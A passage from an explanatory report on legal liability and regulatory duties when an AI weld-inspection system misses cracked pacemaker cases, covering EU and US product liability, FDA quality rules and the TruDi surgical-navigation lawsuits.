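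Compulsory insurance would achieve more for about the same money. The supplier would pay roughly $3 a case, plus the insurer's costs and profit, and the insurer would spread the risk over many suppliers. If all 50 escapes in the two months after the polishing change injured patients, the awards would total $15 million. An insurer could cover that, but the AI's savings would run out. The policy would have to cover pacemakers that fail years after the supplier made the cases, and its limit would have to be high enough for a series of injuries from one cause.

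A compensation fund could help patients whom insurance leaves out, such as those whose supplier has closed or let its policy lapse. Suppliers might pay into it according to how many cases they make. But a flat charge costs a careless supplier no more than a careful one, whereas an insurer can ask for evidence of monthly tests with cracked cases and charge more to suppliers that can't provide it.

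The European Parliament's 2017 resolution asked the Commission to consider electronic personality, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The insurance and the fund do not require the AI to be a person, since the law can order its owner to buy the policy or pay into the fund.

Compensation alone would not tell the patient what went wrong. An insurer might settle quickly and quietly, and the settlements after the Therac-25 accidents left the public knowing little about their causes. Suing the AI would not solve this, because the supplier and the vendor hold the inspection pictures, the validation report and the process-change records. A compensation scheme could require them to hand these over whenever it pays a claim.

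## Who compensates the patient: liability of the device maker, its suppliers and the AI vendor

An inspection AI can't pay compensation, so the patient with the leaking pacemaker has to claim from a person or a company, most obviously the device maker, whose name is on the pacemaker. The patient has to show that the case was cracked and that the crack led to the injury, but the claim can usually succeed without any evidence about the AI. It is harder in the United States, where federal law protects the makers of approved implants from many claims, and harder still when AI inside the device guides the treatment.

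### Careless companies and defective products

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, that it took too little, and that this caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for how much care is enough in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this test, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

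Suppose that retesting the AI after a change of polish costs $5,000, that one change in 50 makes the AI perform as badly as this one did, that one in ten of the cracked cases it misses injures a patient, and that each injury costs $300,000. This change let through about 48 extra cracked cases, which would cost patients about $1.45 million. Since one change in 50 would cause a loss of that size, a retest is worth about $29,000, and it was careless to skip it to save $5,000.

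Liability for expected misses is harder to decide. At the two thresholds tried on packaging seals, catching one more cracked case would have meant rejecting about 1,900 good ones. At $20 a case, that would cost $38,000, which is more than the expected saving of $30,000. But if one missed case in five injured somebody, the saving would be $60,000 and the supplier ought to tighten the threshold. Courts seldom make this calculation openly, and many people dislike putting a price on an injury. A patient who sues for negligence still has to win some argument of this kind, even though the other side holds most of the figures.

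Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. An early defence of this rule came in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle with a flaw that inspection had missed exploded in a waitress's hand. The Supreme Court of California let her win because such accidents usually mean somebody was careless. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted a simpler rule, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from its defective products however careful it was. He argued that the manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against them, and can spread the cost of the rest over all its customers, while the victim can do neither. The same court adopted strict liability in 1963, and most American states followed.

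Strict liability still requires a defect, and American lawyers distinguish three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* counts such a departure as a defect "even though all possible care was exercised". A design defect is a fault in the plan, so every unit has it. The patient normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. A product has a warning defect if its maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced the risk. Design and warning claims are strict mostly in name, because they depend on what a reasonable company would have done.

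A cracked pacemaker case is a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design, whether an AI, a person or nobody inspected it. It also doesn't matter whether the AI's miss fell within its validated error rate or was caused by the new polish. The patient doesn't have to explain how a neural network scores a photograph, and the device maker can't defend itself by proving that the network was excellent.

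### The claim in Europe

European countries have had strict product liability since a 1985 directive. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces that directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A pacemaker placed on the market by that date stays under the old rules, even if a surgeon implants it in 2027.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive doesn't use the three American categories. The device maker might try to excuse an expected miss by arguing that no inspection is perfect, so the public is entitled to expect only that very few cases leak.

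Judges applying the 1985 directive mostly rejected arguments of this kind. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to find it. The English High Court still held the infected blood defective, because the public expected clean blood and nobody had told patients otherwise. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, another English judge was less strict and thought that a court may sometimes consider whether the risk was avoidable. But that hip had been made as its designers intended, so a cracked pacemaker case is much more like the infected blood.

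The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the European Union's new directive, state that people may expect an especially high level of safety from life-sustaining medical devices. They also state that a device maker cannot escape liability just by listing everything that could go wrong.

They also allow a court to treat a device as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one proven defective. The rule comes from a 2015 EU Court of Justice judgment on pacemakers and defibrillators sold by companies that became part of Boston Scientific. The component that sealed the pacemakers could gradually degrade. The court held that patients didn't have to prove a fault in their own device, and that the cost of surgery to replace it could count as damage.

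The production-series rule could make a drift miss much more expensive than an expected miss. After the polishing change, about one in 3,300 cases was cracked and escaped detection, compared with one in 100,000 in an ordinary year. Patients who received any of the 167,000 pacemakers made in those two months could argue that theirs was defective too, and claim for its replacement. Whether they would win is uncertain, because one in 3,300 is still a small risk and replacement surgery is itself dangerous. A patient with a pacemaker from an ordinary year would have a much weaker argument.

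### Whom the patient can sue, and with what evidence

The patient can sue the device maker, the case supplier or both. Under the directive, a component maker is liable if its defective component made the finished product defective. The two companies are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from either. If the device maker is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are also liable. Distributors are liable only if the patient asks who supplied them and they fail to answer within a month. These companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the patient, and countries may not cap the amount.

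The company also owes the patient the full award when a defective product and a third party's mistake together cause the injury. It can't reduce that amount by blaming a line inspector who should have caught the crack or a careless AI vendor.

The patient has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in a form an outsider can understand. The defendant may have to compile documents for this purpose. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. The patient can also rely on several presumptions, each of which the defendant may try to rebut.

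| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | The supplier refuses to hand over its weld pictures |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The case breaks a device rule on keeping fluids out |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect | The pacemaker suddenly stops pacing years before its battery should run out |
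| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link | Moisture got in through the crack, and the pacing stopped |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the link or both | Nobody can tell whether the case cracked at the factory or when the surgeon removed it |

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A supplier that deleted its pictures years ago hasn't refused to hand them over, so the first presumption may not apply. The recitals extend the presumption about safety rules to products that lack a logging function required by law, but this concerns records made by the product itself, and a pacemaker casing doesn't record its own inspection.

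Most defences are weak when the defect is a cracked case. A company can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product, but the crack was there when the case left the welder. A component maker can blame the design of the finished product or the instructions it received. That defence wouldn't help the supplier even if the device maker had ordered the new polish, because the polish hid the crack but didn't cause it.

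The supplier's lawyers may be most tempted to argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, because even the best available AI could not see the crack. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a very similar argument in 1995, after a mineral-water bottle with a hairline crack exploded and injured a child. The bottler said that no inspection could have found the crack. The court held that the defence covers only dangers that science has not yet recognised, so it did not cover a known danger that inspection had missed in one bottle. Weld cracks are a known danger in the pacemaker industry, so the defence would probably fail there too.

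A patient's claim may be too late even if the company has no other defence. The claim must start within three years of the patient learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and within ten years of the product going on the market. The ten-year limit becomes 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. If moisture seeps slowly through a crack in a pacemaker and the device fails suddenly after 11 years, the extension probably wouldn't apply, because the patient was well until the failure, even though the defect had been hidden all that time.

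### Which countries have adopted the directive

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many governments were slow to pass them. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the 9 December deadline, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

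Germany has since passed its new product liability law, in a Bundestag vote scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*; *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 1 December, the new rules were due to cover apps, software and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

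If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a patient there can't normally rely on the directive against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a separate claim against the state for the delay. If a cracked casing caused the injury, the delay would make only a modest difference, mainly the loss of the new rules on evidence, because the older law already imposes strict liability.

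Some differences will remain even after every country has implemented the directive. It is supposed to set the same level of protection everywhere, but it lets countries remove the defence about scientific knowledge, and Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to do without it. Finnish and Swedish drafts also use softer wording than "excessive difficulties" for the last presumption in the table, and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

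### Whether the inspection AI is part of the pacemaker

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes on a disk, inside a machine or through the cloud. A company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The AI vendor is therefore the manufacturer of its system, and the patient might ask whether that system is a component of the pacemaker.

European Union law defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product or connects with it. The titanium case qualifies. The inspection AI does not, because it stays in the factory and is not part of the finished pacemaker, though the batch record may mention it. If photographing the weld counted as connecting the inspection station with the case, the factory's lamps and conveyor belts would be components too. The AI isn't a "related service" either, because that means a digital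 service without which the product can't perform one of its functions, and the pacemaker works without the AI.

Even if a court classified the AI as a component, the vendor would be liable as a component supplier only if the AI had caused the pacemaker to be defective. In this case, the welder caused the crack that the AI failed to stop.

The directive treats digital manufacturing files as products, including files like the one that steers the welding laser. Its recitals give the example of a faulty design file for a 3D-printed object that hurts someone. If a faulty file made the laser crack the weld, the patient could claim against whoever supplied the file.

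The patient has a better argument against the vendor if the inspection AI is a defective product in its own right. Courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. An inspection AI for pacemaker welds has much the same purpose. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim, so the patient doesn't need to have bought the AI or even heard of it.

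This argument is weak for an expected miss. Failure to prevent damage is only one circumstance a court must consider, and the vendor can reply that its professional buyer knew the detector misses up to 1% of cracks. A smoke alarm that missed one fire in a hundred would be harder to defend, because families rely on it alone and don't validate it. On the other hand, the patient never agreed to the 1%, and safety under the directive depends on what the public may expect. No court seems to have decided this question.

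Liability for a drift miss may depend on who controlled the AI. The vendor could say that its software worked when delivered and became unreliable only when the supplier changed the polish. That defence fails if the defect comes from software still within the vendor's control, or from a missing update that was needed for safety and within the vendor's control. Being able to send updates is enough to count as control. A vendor that can update the model remotely might therefore stay liable for longer than one that hands over a locked model and keeps no control over it. But the vendor could still deny that the software was defective if it had instructed the supplier to retest after every process change.

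Some suppliers train their own inspection AI. The directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as the product's manufacturer, so such a supplier could be liable for both the case and the AI. The patient would gain very little from the extra claim, because it would be against the same company. Suing the AI vendor matters most when the device maker and the supplier are both insolvent.

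In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI's output or its failure to produce one. The presumption might have helped a patient who could show that the vendor had hidden its model's trouble with reflections, but not that this trouble made the model miss a particular crack. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs fault-based claims about AI. The withdrawal makes little difference to the pacemaker patient, but it matters more to people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as a job applicant unfairly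 rejected by a hiring program.

### When American law blocks the claim

In the United States, the patient's strict liability claim arises under state law, and federal law may override, or "preempt", it. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

How far federal law blocks a patient's state claims depends on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after the wire of her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device as substantially equivalent to older ones, without fully reviewing its safety. The Supreme Court let her claims go ahead. Premarket approval, the route for most new Class III devices, is far more demanding. Crowell & Moring's *Medical Device Lawsuit Watch* (2008) listed its effect on state claims as a question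 the Supreme Court would soon decide.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that patients can't bring state-law claims over a device with premarket approval if those claims would impose safety requirements different from or additional to the FDA's. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. The court reasoned that premarket approval sets federal requirements for a particular device, because the FDA reviews its design, manufacture and labelling in detail and the maker may not change them freely. A jury that finds the device unsafe imposes a different requirement by deciding that the maker should have done something else. Justice Antonin Scalia added that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients whom the device has helped. Justice Ruth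 Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, didn't believe that Congress had meant to take away patients' remedies in a law it passed to make devices safer.

Patients can still claim damages under state law, but only for breaches of duties that match the federal ones, since these "parallel" duties add nothing to the federal requirements. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the court had also held that patients can't sue merely because a company deceived the FDA. The patient must therefore show conduct that broke a federal requirement and would also be wrong under ordinary state law.

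A cracked case looks like good grounds for a parallel claim. The FDA approved a sealed pacemaker, state law forbids selling products that depart from their design, and this one did. Showing a breach of federal law is harder. For a drift miss, the patient can point to the missing retest and the federal rules on validation. For an expected miss, everyone may have followed the approved procedures, and the patient's only evidence of a breach is the crack itself. The Supreme Court observed in *Riegel* that the FDA requires approved devices to be made with "almost no deviations" from their specifications. The patient's lawyer would argue that this standard is strict, but the device maker's lawyer would reply that "almost" allows some deviations.

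The history of the inspection can matter in an American case, even though carelessness is irrelevant under strict liability. Because of preemption, the patient may have to find a rule that was broken, and the easiest rules to break are those that govern how the factory tests its parts and tools.

Patients may have to identify the federal requirement a company violated before they have seen any of its records. In litigation over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis defibrillator wires, a federal appeals court in 2010 upheld the dismissal of claims that named no specific federal requirement, although the patients said they needed the company's documents to identify one. Another appeals court was more lenient that year in *Bausch v. Stryker*, a case about a hip implant. It accepted that a breach of the general quality rules could support a claim and that a patient can't be expected to quote confidential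 files in a complaint. Dismissals remain common. In September 2026, a federal judge in Texas found a family's claims over a man's death preempted by federal law and gave them 28 days to amend their complaint, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (2026).

The case supplier has its own protection. In the 1990s some companies stopped selling materials for implants because supplying a few cents' worth of plastic could expose them to years of lawsuits. DuPont, whose Teflon had gone into a failed jaw implant, won nearly all of its cases but spent millions defending them. Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets suppliers of raw materials and component parts for implants leave a patient's lawsuit early, unless they also made or sold the implant, or caused the harm by supplying something that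 failed to meet the contract or the agreed specifications.

A supplier of cracked cases would normally lose this protection, because no specification for a sealed case allows a crack through the weld. Each cracked case fails that specification even if the supplier can point to a contract that tolerated ten bad cases in a million, because the tolerance only limits how many failures the buyer will accept in a batch.

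| What went wrong | Claim against the device maker | Claim against the case supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weld is cracked, contrary to the approved specification | Possible, if the patient can show a breach of federal requirements | Possible, because the case failed its specification |
| The weld meets the specification, but the approved wall is too thin | Blocked by preemption | Blocked by the 1998 Act |
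| The approved warning leaves out a known risk | Blocked by preemption in most cases | Blocked by the 1998 Act |
| The weld was cracked, but the hospital threw the pacemaker away | Probably fails for lack of proof | Probably fails for lack of proof |

In the second and third rows, a patient injured by a badly designed implant may have nobody to sue. The hospital is liable only if its own staff were careless, and the FDA is generally immune for its decision to approve a device. A European patient with the same pacemaker could still argue that the device was less safe than the public may expect, because regulatory approval is not a general defence there.

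The 1998 Act does not protect the AI vendor, because the vendor's software never becomes part of the implant. But the patient would struggle to sue the vendor under strict liability. The *Restatement* defines products mainly as tangible things, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. The patient could also sue for negligence. A company that takes on work for someone else, knowing that strangers' safety depends on it, may owe those strangers reasonable care, and the patient could argue that inspecting welds is such work. The patient would then have to prove that the vendor was careless, and a missed defect does not prove this if the software was expected to miss some.

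### Suing the certifier

When a manufacturer has no money left to compensate injured patients, they look for someone else who could have prevented the harm. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. French inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. PIP went into liquidation and its insurance covered only injuries in France, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality system.

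Certifiers are not on the directive's list of liable companies, so the women had to prove fault. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in Germany that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it along with everyone else. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National law determined whether a certifier that neglected this duty had to pay patients. Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice a few months later.

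A French court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court rejected that finding in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, but the parties continued to dispute which women it owed compensation and how much. More than ten years after the fraud came to light, women with the same implants had received different rulings on the same certifier's liability.

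A patient with a cracked pacemaker would find it hard to hold the certifier liable under either the EU court's test or the French judgments. The case supplier is honest, and a certifier reviewing its files would have found a proper validation report. After the polishing change, the first warning would probably be a cluster of failed pacemakers. If the certifier heard of it and did nothing, patients injured later would have a real claim, but this would not help the first patients.

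### When the AI guides the surgeon

A cracked weld is unusually easy to prove because anyone can compare the device's case with its design drawing. It is harder for patients to prove that the software itself gave bad guidance, as two women in Texas allege in lawsuits over the TruDi Navigation System.

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to recognise parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years before the change. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions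 and other adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

These figures justify an investigation, but they can't show that the AI hurt anyone. The reports are unconfirmed and may be incomplete, and sometimes several describe the same incident. Their number also depends on how many surgeons use the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

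The two lawsuits concern operations by the same surgeon, Marc Dean, to widen a sinus with a small balloon.

| | Erin Ralph | Donna Fernihough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operation | June 2022, Fort Worth | May 2023, Texas |
| Injury alleged | Damage to a carotid artery, a blood clot and a stroke | Damage to a carotid artery and a stroke the same day |
| Main allegation about TruDi | It "misled and misdirected" the surgeon | Its AI made the navigation inconsistent, inaccurate and unreliable |
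| Court | Dallas County District Court | US District Court, Fort Worth |
| Position in February 2026 | Ongoing | Ongoing |

Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, went ahead even though Dean had warned of unresolved problems, and accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries.

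To win a claim that the AI was defective, the women will probably have to show where the screen placed the instrument, where it really was, and why the two differed. A wrong position can have causes other than machine learning. In a recall notice for TruDi, FDA reports a mismatch between the real tip of a cutting tool and the tip on the display, which could lead to leaking spinal fluid or damage to the base of the skull. The notice covers particular tools and a particular software version, and it doesn't establish what happened in either operation.

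Even if the 80% target were proven, it would not be enough to decide a claim about the AI's design. A court would also need to know what the software got right 80% of the time, how large its errors were otherwise, and how well surgeons navigated without it. The claim would depend on those comparisons, much as the supplier's negligence depended on the cost of a stricter threshold. The pacemaker patient does not need to make them, because the pacemaker's case was supposed to have no crack at all.

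Much of the dispute so far has been about evidence. Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court to let her gather evidence, which Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*, describes as an early sign of AI litigation reaching life-science companies. The court granted an order, but in June 2024 the Texas Court of Appeals told it to withdraw that order (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). In January 2025, after suing, she asked the court to make Dean produce evidence, according to a filing listed by the AI Incident Database. Dean is an important witness because he saw the screen, and Ralph's lawyer has said that Dean's records show he had no idea he was near the artery. Dean was also a consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 in fees up to 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and the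 litigation.

Fernihough's case appears to have reached a similar stage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) records her allegations and the companies' denials, but no verdict. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth urged the parties in a suit of the same kind to resolve a dispute over documents between themselves.

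Acclarent's further defence is that it only distributed TruDi and didn't design or make it. Texas law generally protects sellers that did not make the product, with exceptions, such as for a seller that took part in the design. In the EU, a company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, so the same defence would fail if TruDi carried Acclarent's name.

### How the companies divide the bill

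Once a company has compensated a patient, the EU directive lets it recover money, under national law, from others that were also liable. The companies will mostly argue about their contracts, which can't limit the patient's rights but can divide the cost among the companies almost any way they choose.

Suppose all ten expected misses in a year injure patients, and the device maker pays those patients $3 million. The supplier probably promised in its contract to deliver cases that match the drawings, and it may also have agreed to cover the device maker's losses (an indemnity). Because the cases were cracked, the supplier owes the device maker the $3 million. If the contract instead allows up to ten cracked cases per million, the supplier can argue that it delivered what it sold, and the device maker may have to bear the loss itself.

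The supplier then seeks compensation from the AI vendor. If the vendor promised that its AI would catch at least 99% of cracks, it kept its promise in the ordinary year and owes nothing. After the polishing change, the AI caught only 70%, but the promise probably covered only welds like those used for validation. The vendor would still owe something if it had agreed to monitor the AI or had concealed that the AI had trouble with reflections. Which company ultimately pays may therefore depend on whether the crack was an expected miss or a drift miss, even though this hardly affects a European patient's claim.

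A cap in the vendor's contract could still leave the supplier to pay nearly all of the compensation. Software companies often limit their liability to one year's fees and exclude indirect losses, and courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. If all 50 escapes after the polishing change injured patients, $15 million would be owed. A vendor whose liability was capped at a yearly fee of $100,000 would pay less than 1% of that, even if the failure was largely its fault. The supplier can ask for a higher cap, but a small vendor may have neither the money nor the insurance to honour it.

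The EU directive protects some small software companies more directly, by letting a manufacturer that builds their software into its product agree never to seek recourse from them for a defect. The rule applies to software that is a component, so it would cover a start-up that writes code for the pacemaker itself. It probably would not cover one that writes inspection software, which would have to rely on ordinary contract law for the same protection.

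Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnities and recourse clauses and to secure access to information they might need to defend a claim. The case supplier would need the vendor's test results and its list of known weaknesses. The contract could also require the supplier to tell the vendor about process changes, and the vendor to say before production restarts whether the AI needs a retest. Such a clause would have cost almost nothing and could have stopped most of the 50 cracked cases before any patient needed compensation.

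## Who answers to the regulator: the manufacturer's quality duties and its named officers

Regulators, unlike patients who sue, can act before a device injures anyone. Device makers must run a quality system, the set of procedures, records and assigned jobs that controls what a company makes. Under American law, a device is "adulterated" if its maker broke the quality rules, even if the device itself works perfectly. FDA usually starts with a warning letter, but it can also ask a court to seize the devices or halt production. Under eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), the government's online text of the rules, FDA can also take action against "any person responsible for the failure to comply", including individuals.

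### One standard for both markets

Since 2 February 2026, the US regulation has consisted mostly of ISO 13485, an international standard that the regulation makes legally binding. FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) states that the standard was "substantially similar" to the agency's older rules and that many companies were already complying with both. European manufacturers commonly use the same standard to meet the quality-system requirements of the EU Medical Device Regulation.

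Since the change, FDA's inspectors can ask for a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, including those from before February 2026, according to the agency's questions and answers, *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Under the old regulation, inspectors couldn't get these documents. If an auditor at the device maker wrote that the case supplier had no rule about retesting its AI, FDA can now find out who received the audit and what they did about it. Auditors may write more guardedly as a result, although manufacturers already had to show such documents to other regulators. An ISO 13485 certificate doesn't exempt a manufacturer from FDA inspection.

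### Controlling the case supplier

The American regulation doesn't apply to companies that make only components, so it doesn't bind the case supplier directly. Suppliers can follow the standard voluntarily, or a contract can require them to (ISO, 2017). The supplier's duties therefore come mainly from its contract with the device maker.

The device maker keeps its own duties when it buys the cases from a supplier. Under clause 7.4 of the standard, it must choose suppliers by their ability to meet its requirements, monitor them and check what they deliver, with more checking where the risk is greater. Where applicable, it must also get the supplier's written agreement to give notice before any change that affects whether the product meets those requirements.

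The new polish could easily fall outside an agreement like that. It left the cases as strong as before, so a manager at the supplier might honestly conclude there was nothing to report. The polish affected only the AI's ability to find cracks. A device maker that understood this would have asked for notice of any change in how the welds look.

FDA treats contractors that make or sterilise whole devices differently from component suppliers. *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the manual FDA inspectors have used since February, describes these contractors' work as an extension of the device maker's own process. Both companies must comply, but the device maker is ultimately responsible, and FDA should consider action against it too if the contractor has serious problems. With a component supplier, FDA has to rely more on the device maker's control of its purchases. Under the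 manual, weaknesses in purchasing and in product checks can together amount to a major deficiency, because control of components depends on both.

### Validating the weld and the AI

Clause 7.5.6 of the standard, *Validation of processes for production and service provision*, requires manufacturers to validate a process when later measurement can't or doesn't verify its output, so that faults appear only once the product is in use. Welding is a common example, because a camera shows only the surface and measuring a weld's strength usually means breaking it. Even with a good inspection AI, the supplier still has to show that its welding process, using qualified equipment and staff, consistently produces sound welds.

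The AI needs its own validation. The standard has three clauses on software: 4.1.6 for software that runs the quality system, 7.5.6 for production software, and 7.6 for monitoring and measurement software. The inspection AI falls under the last two, while 4.1.6 would cover the quality agent that drafts reports and books retests. In the text reproduced by the British standards body BSI, clause 4.1.6 requires validation before first use and, "as appropriate", after changes to the software "or its application". Clause 7.5.6 has the same rule.

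Whether the supplier broke that rule depends on what counts as the AI's application. The supplier changed neither the model nor its threshold, but it started using the model on welds with a different finish, which seems a clear change in application. Under the standard, a requirement qualified by "as appropriate" counts as appropriate unless the company can justify leaving it out, so the supplier's lawyers would have a weak argument if they replied, as they might, that the phrase leaves the decision to the company. ISO gives meeting product requirements and managing risks as reasons why a requirement would be necessary.

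How much testing software needs depends on risk. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (3 February 2026) is guidance rather than law, but it expressly covers AI tools used in production. FDA wants manufacturers to consider every reasonably foreseeable failure, even unlikely ones such as a power cut. A new surface finish that causes a camera-based inspection to fail is surely at least as foreseeable. If a failure could foreseeably make a device unsafe, FDA calls the software "high process risk" and expects testing in proportion to the danger to patients. Software that accepts or rejects products with little or no human review generally belongs in this group.

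A human check can therefore reduce the amount of testing a company has to do. FDA compares two systems that order materials and deliver them to the production line. In one, a qualified person checks the materials before use, so a mix-up should not endanger patients and the software is not high risk. In the other, the software also does the checking, so it is high risk. By this reasoning, the supplier could put a line inspector after the AI and argue for lighter validation. This would make sense only if the inspector could catch the cracks the AI missed. If the inspector usually just agreed with the AI, the supplier would have cut back validation without adding much protection.

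The supplier can start from the vendor's test results, and FDA suggests auditing the vendor or, if that isn't practical, reviewing its certificates and development records. But validation must cover the supplier's intended use, and the vendor may never have seen this supplier's welds. FDA also wants software to stay in a "validated state" for as long as it is in use, and lets manufacturers count continuous monitoring towards this. Monthly tests with known cracked cases should count as such monitoring.

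Since the pacemaker has premarket approval, the device maker must also tell FDA about some changes in how the pacemaker is made. If a change to production software could foreseeably make the device unsafe, FDA recommends a 30-day notice. Otherwise, an annual report may be enough. Replacing human weld inspectors with an AI would probably call for the notice, but the device maker can send one only if the supplier has told it about the AI.

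### Names on the records

The standard seldom specifies job titles, but clause 8.2.6 requires a company to record who authorised the release of a product and, for implants, which personnel performed any inspection or test. The implant requirement is awkward to apply when an AI does the inspection. An accurate record would give the model's version, its threshold and the name of the person running the station. Entering only the line inspector's name would be simpler, but would lead later readers to think that a person had examined the weld.

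FDA asks for similar detail about software validation. The record should describe the intended use, the risks, the tests and any problems, and state whether the software is acceptable. It should also include who did the testing and when, and a signature where one is necessary. FDA's sample record ends with a date and the name Jane Smith.

The table shows one way to divide these signatures in the pacemaker case, assuming the contract binds the supplier to ISO 13485 and the 1% miss rate was justified.

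| Record | Who signs | Does an expected miss break a duty? | Does a drift miss break a duty? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of the supplier and purchase terms | Device maker's head of quality | No | Perhaps, if the terms did not require notice of such changes |
| Validation report for the AI | Validating engineer | No | Yes, because nobody validated the AI for the new finish |
| Approval of the new polish | Supplier's quality manager | No | Yes, because nobody assessed its effect on inspection |
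| Release of a batch of cases | Supplier's quality manager | No | Probably not, unless there were signs of trouble |
| Release of the finished pacemaker | Device maker's head of quality | No | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Investigation of the failed pacemaker | Device maker's complaint investigator | Only if the investigation is poor | Only if the investigation is poor |

An expected miss probably doesn't break a quality-system duty, since the standard requires controlled processes and cannot guarantee perfect products. The cracked pacemaker could still count as adulterated under another part of the American statute, which covers products whose quality falls below what their makers claim. The supplier's failure to assess the new polish is much more serious. FDA lists failure to assess the risks of a process change beforehand among the findings that can put an inspection in its worst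 category, "Official Action Indicated". The supplier made the mistake, but FDA would direct most of its questions to the device maker.

The device maker must investigate any complaint that a pacemaker may not have met its specification. If it has already investigated a similar complaint, the eCFR allows it to skip the new investigation and record why. After a few leaking cases, the next one looks very similar, so this exception makes it easier to mistake a miss caused by drift for an expected one. Traceability is the safeguard, because makers of life-sustaining devices must be able to trace components that could cause a failure. The investigator can therefore look up when the supplier made each leaking case, and several from the same two months would suggest drift.

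### Officers convicted without knowing

The quality rules let companies decide who signs what, but a chief executive who signs nothing can still be at risk under American criminal law. Shipping an adulterated device is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison, and the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) notes that prosecutors don't have to prove intent. A felony normally requires an intent to defraud or mislead.

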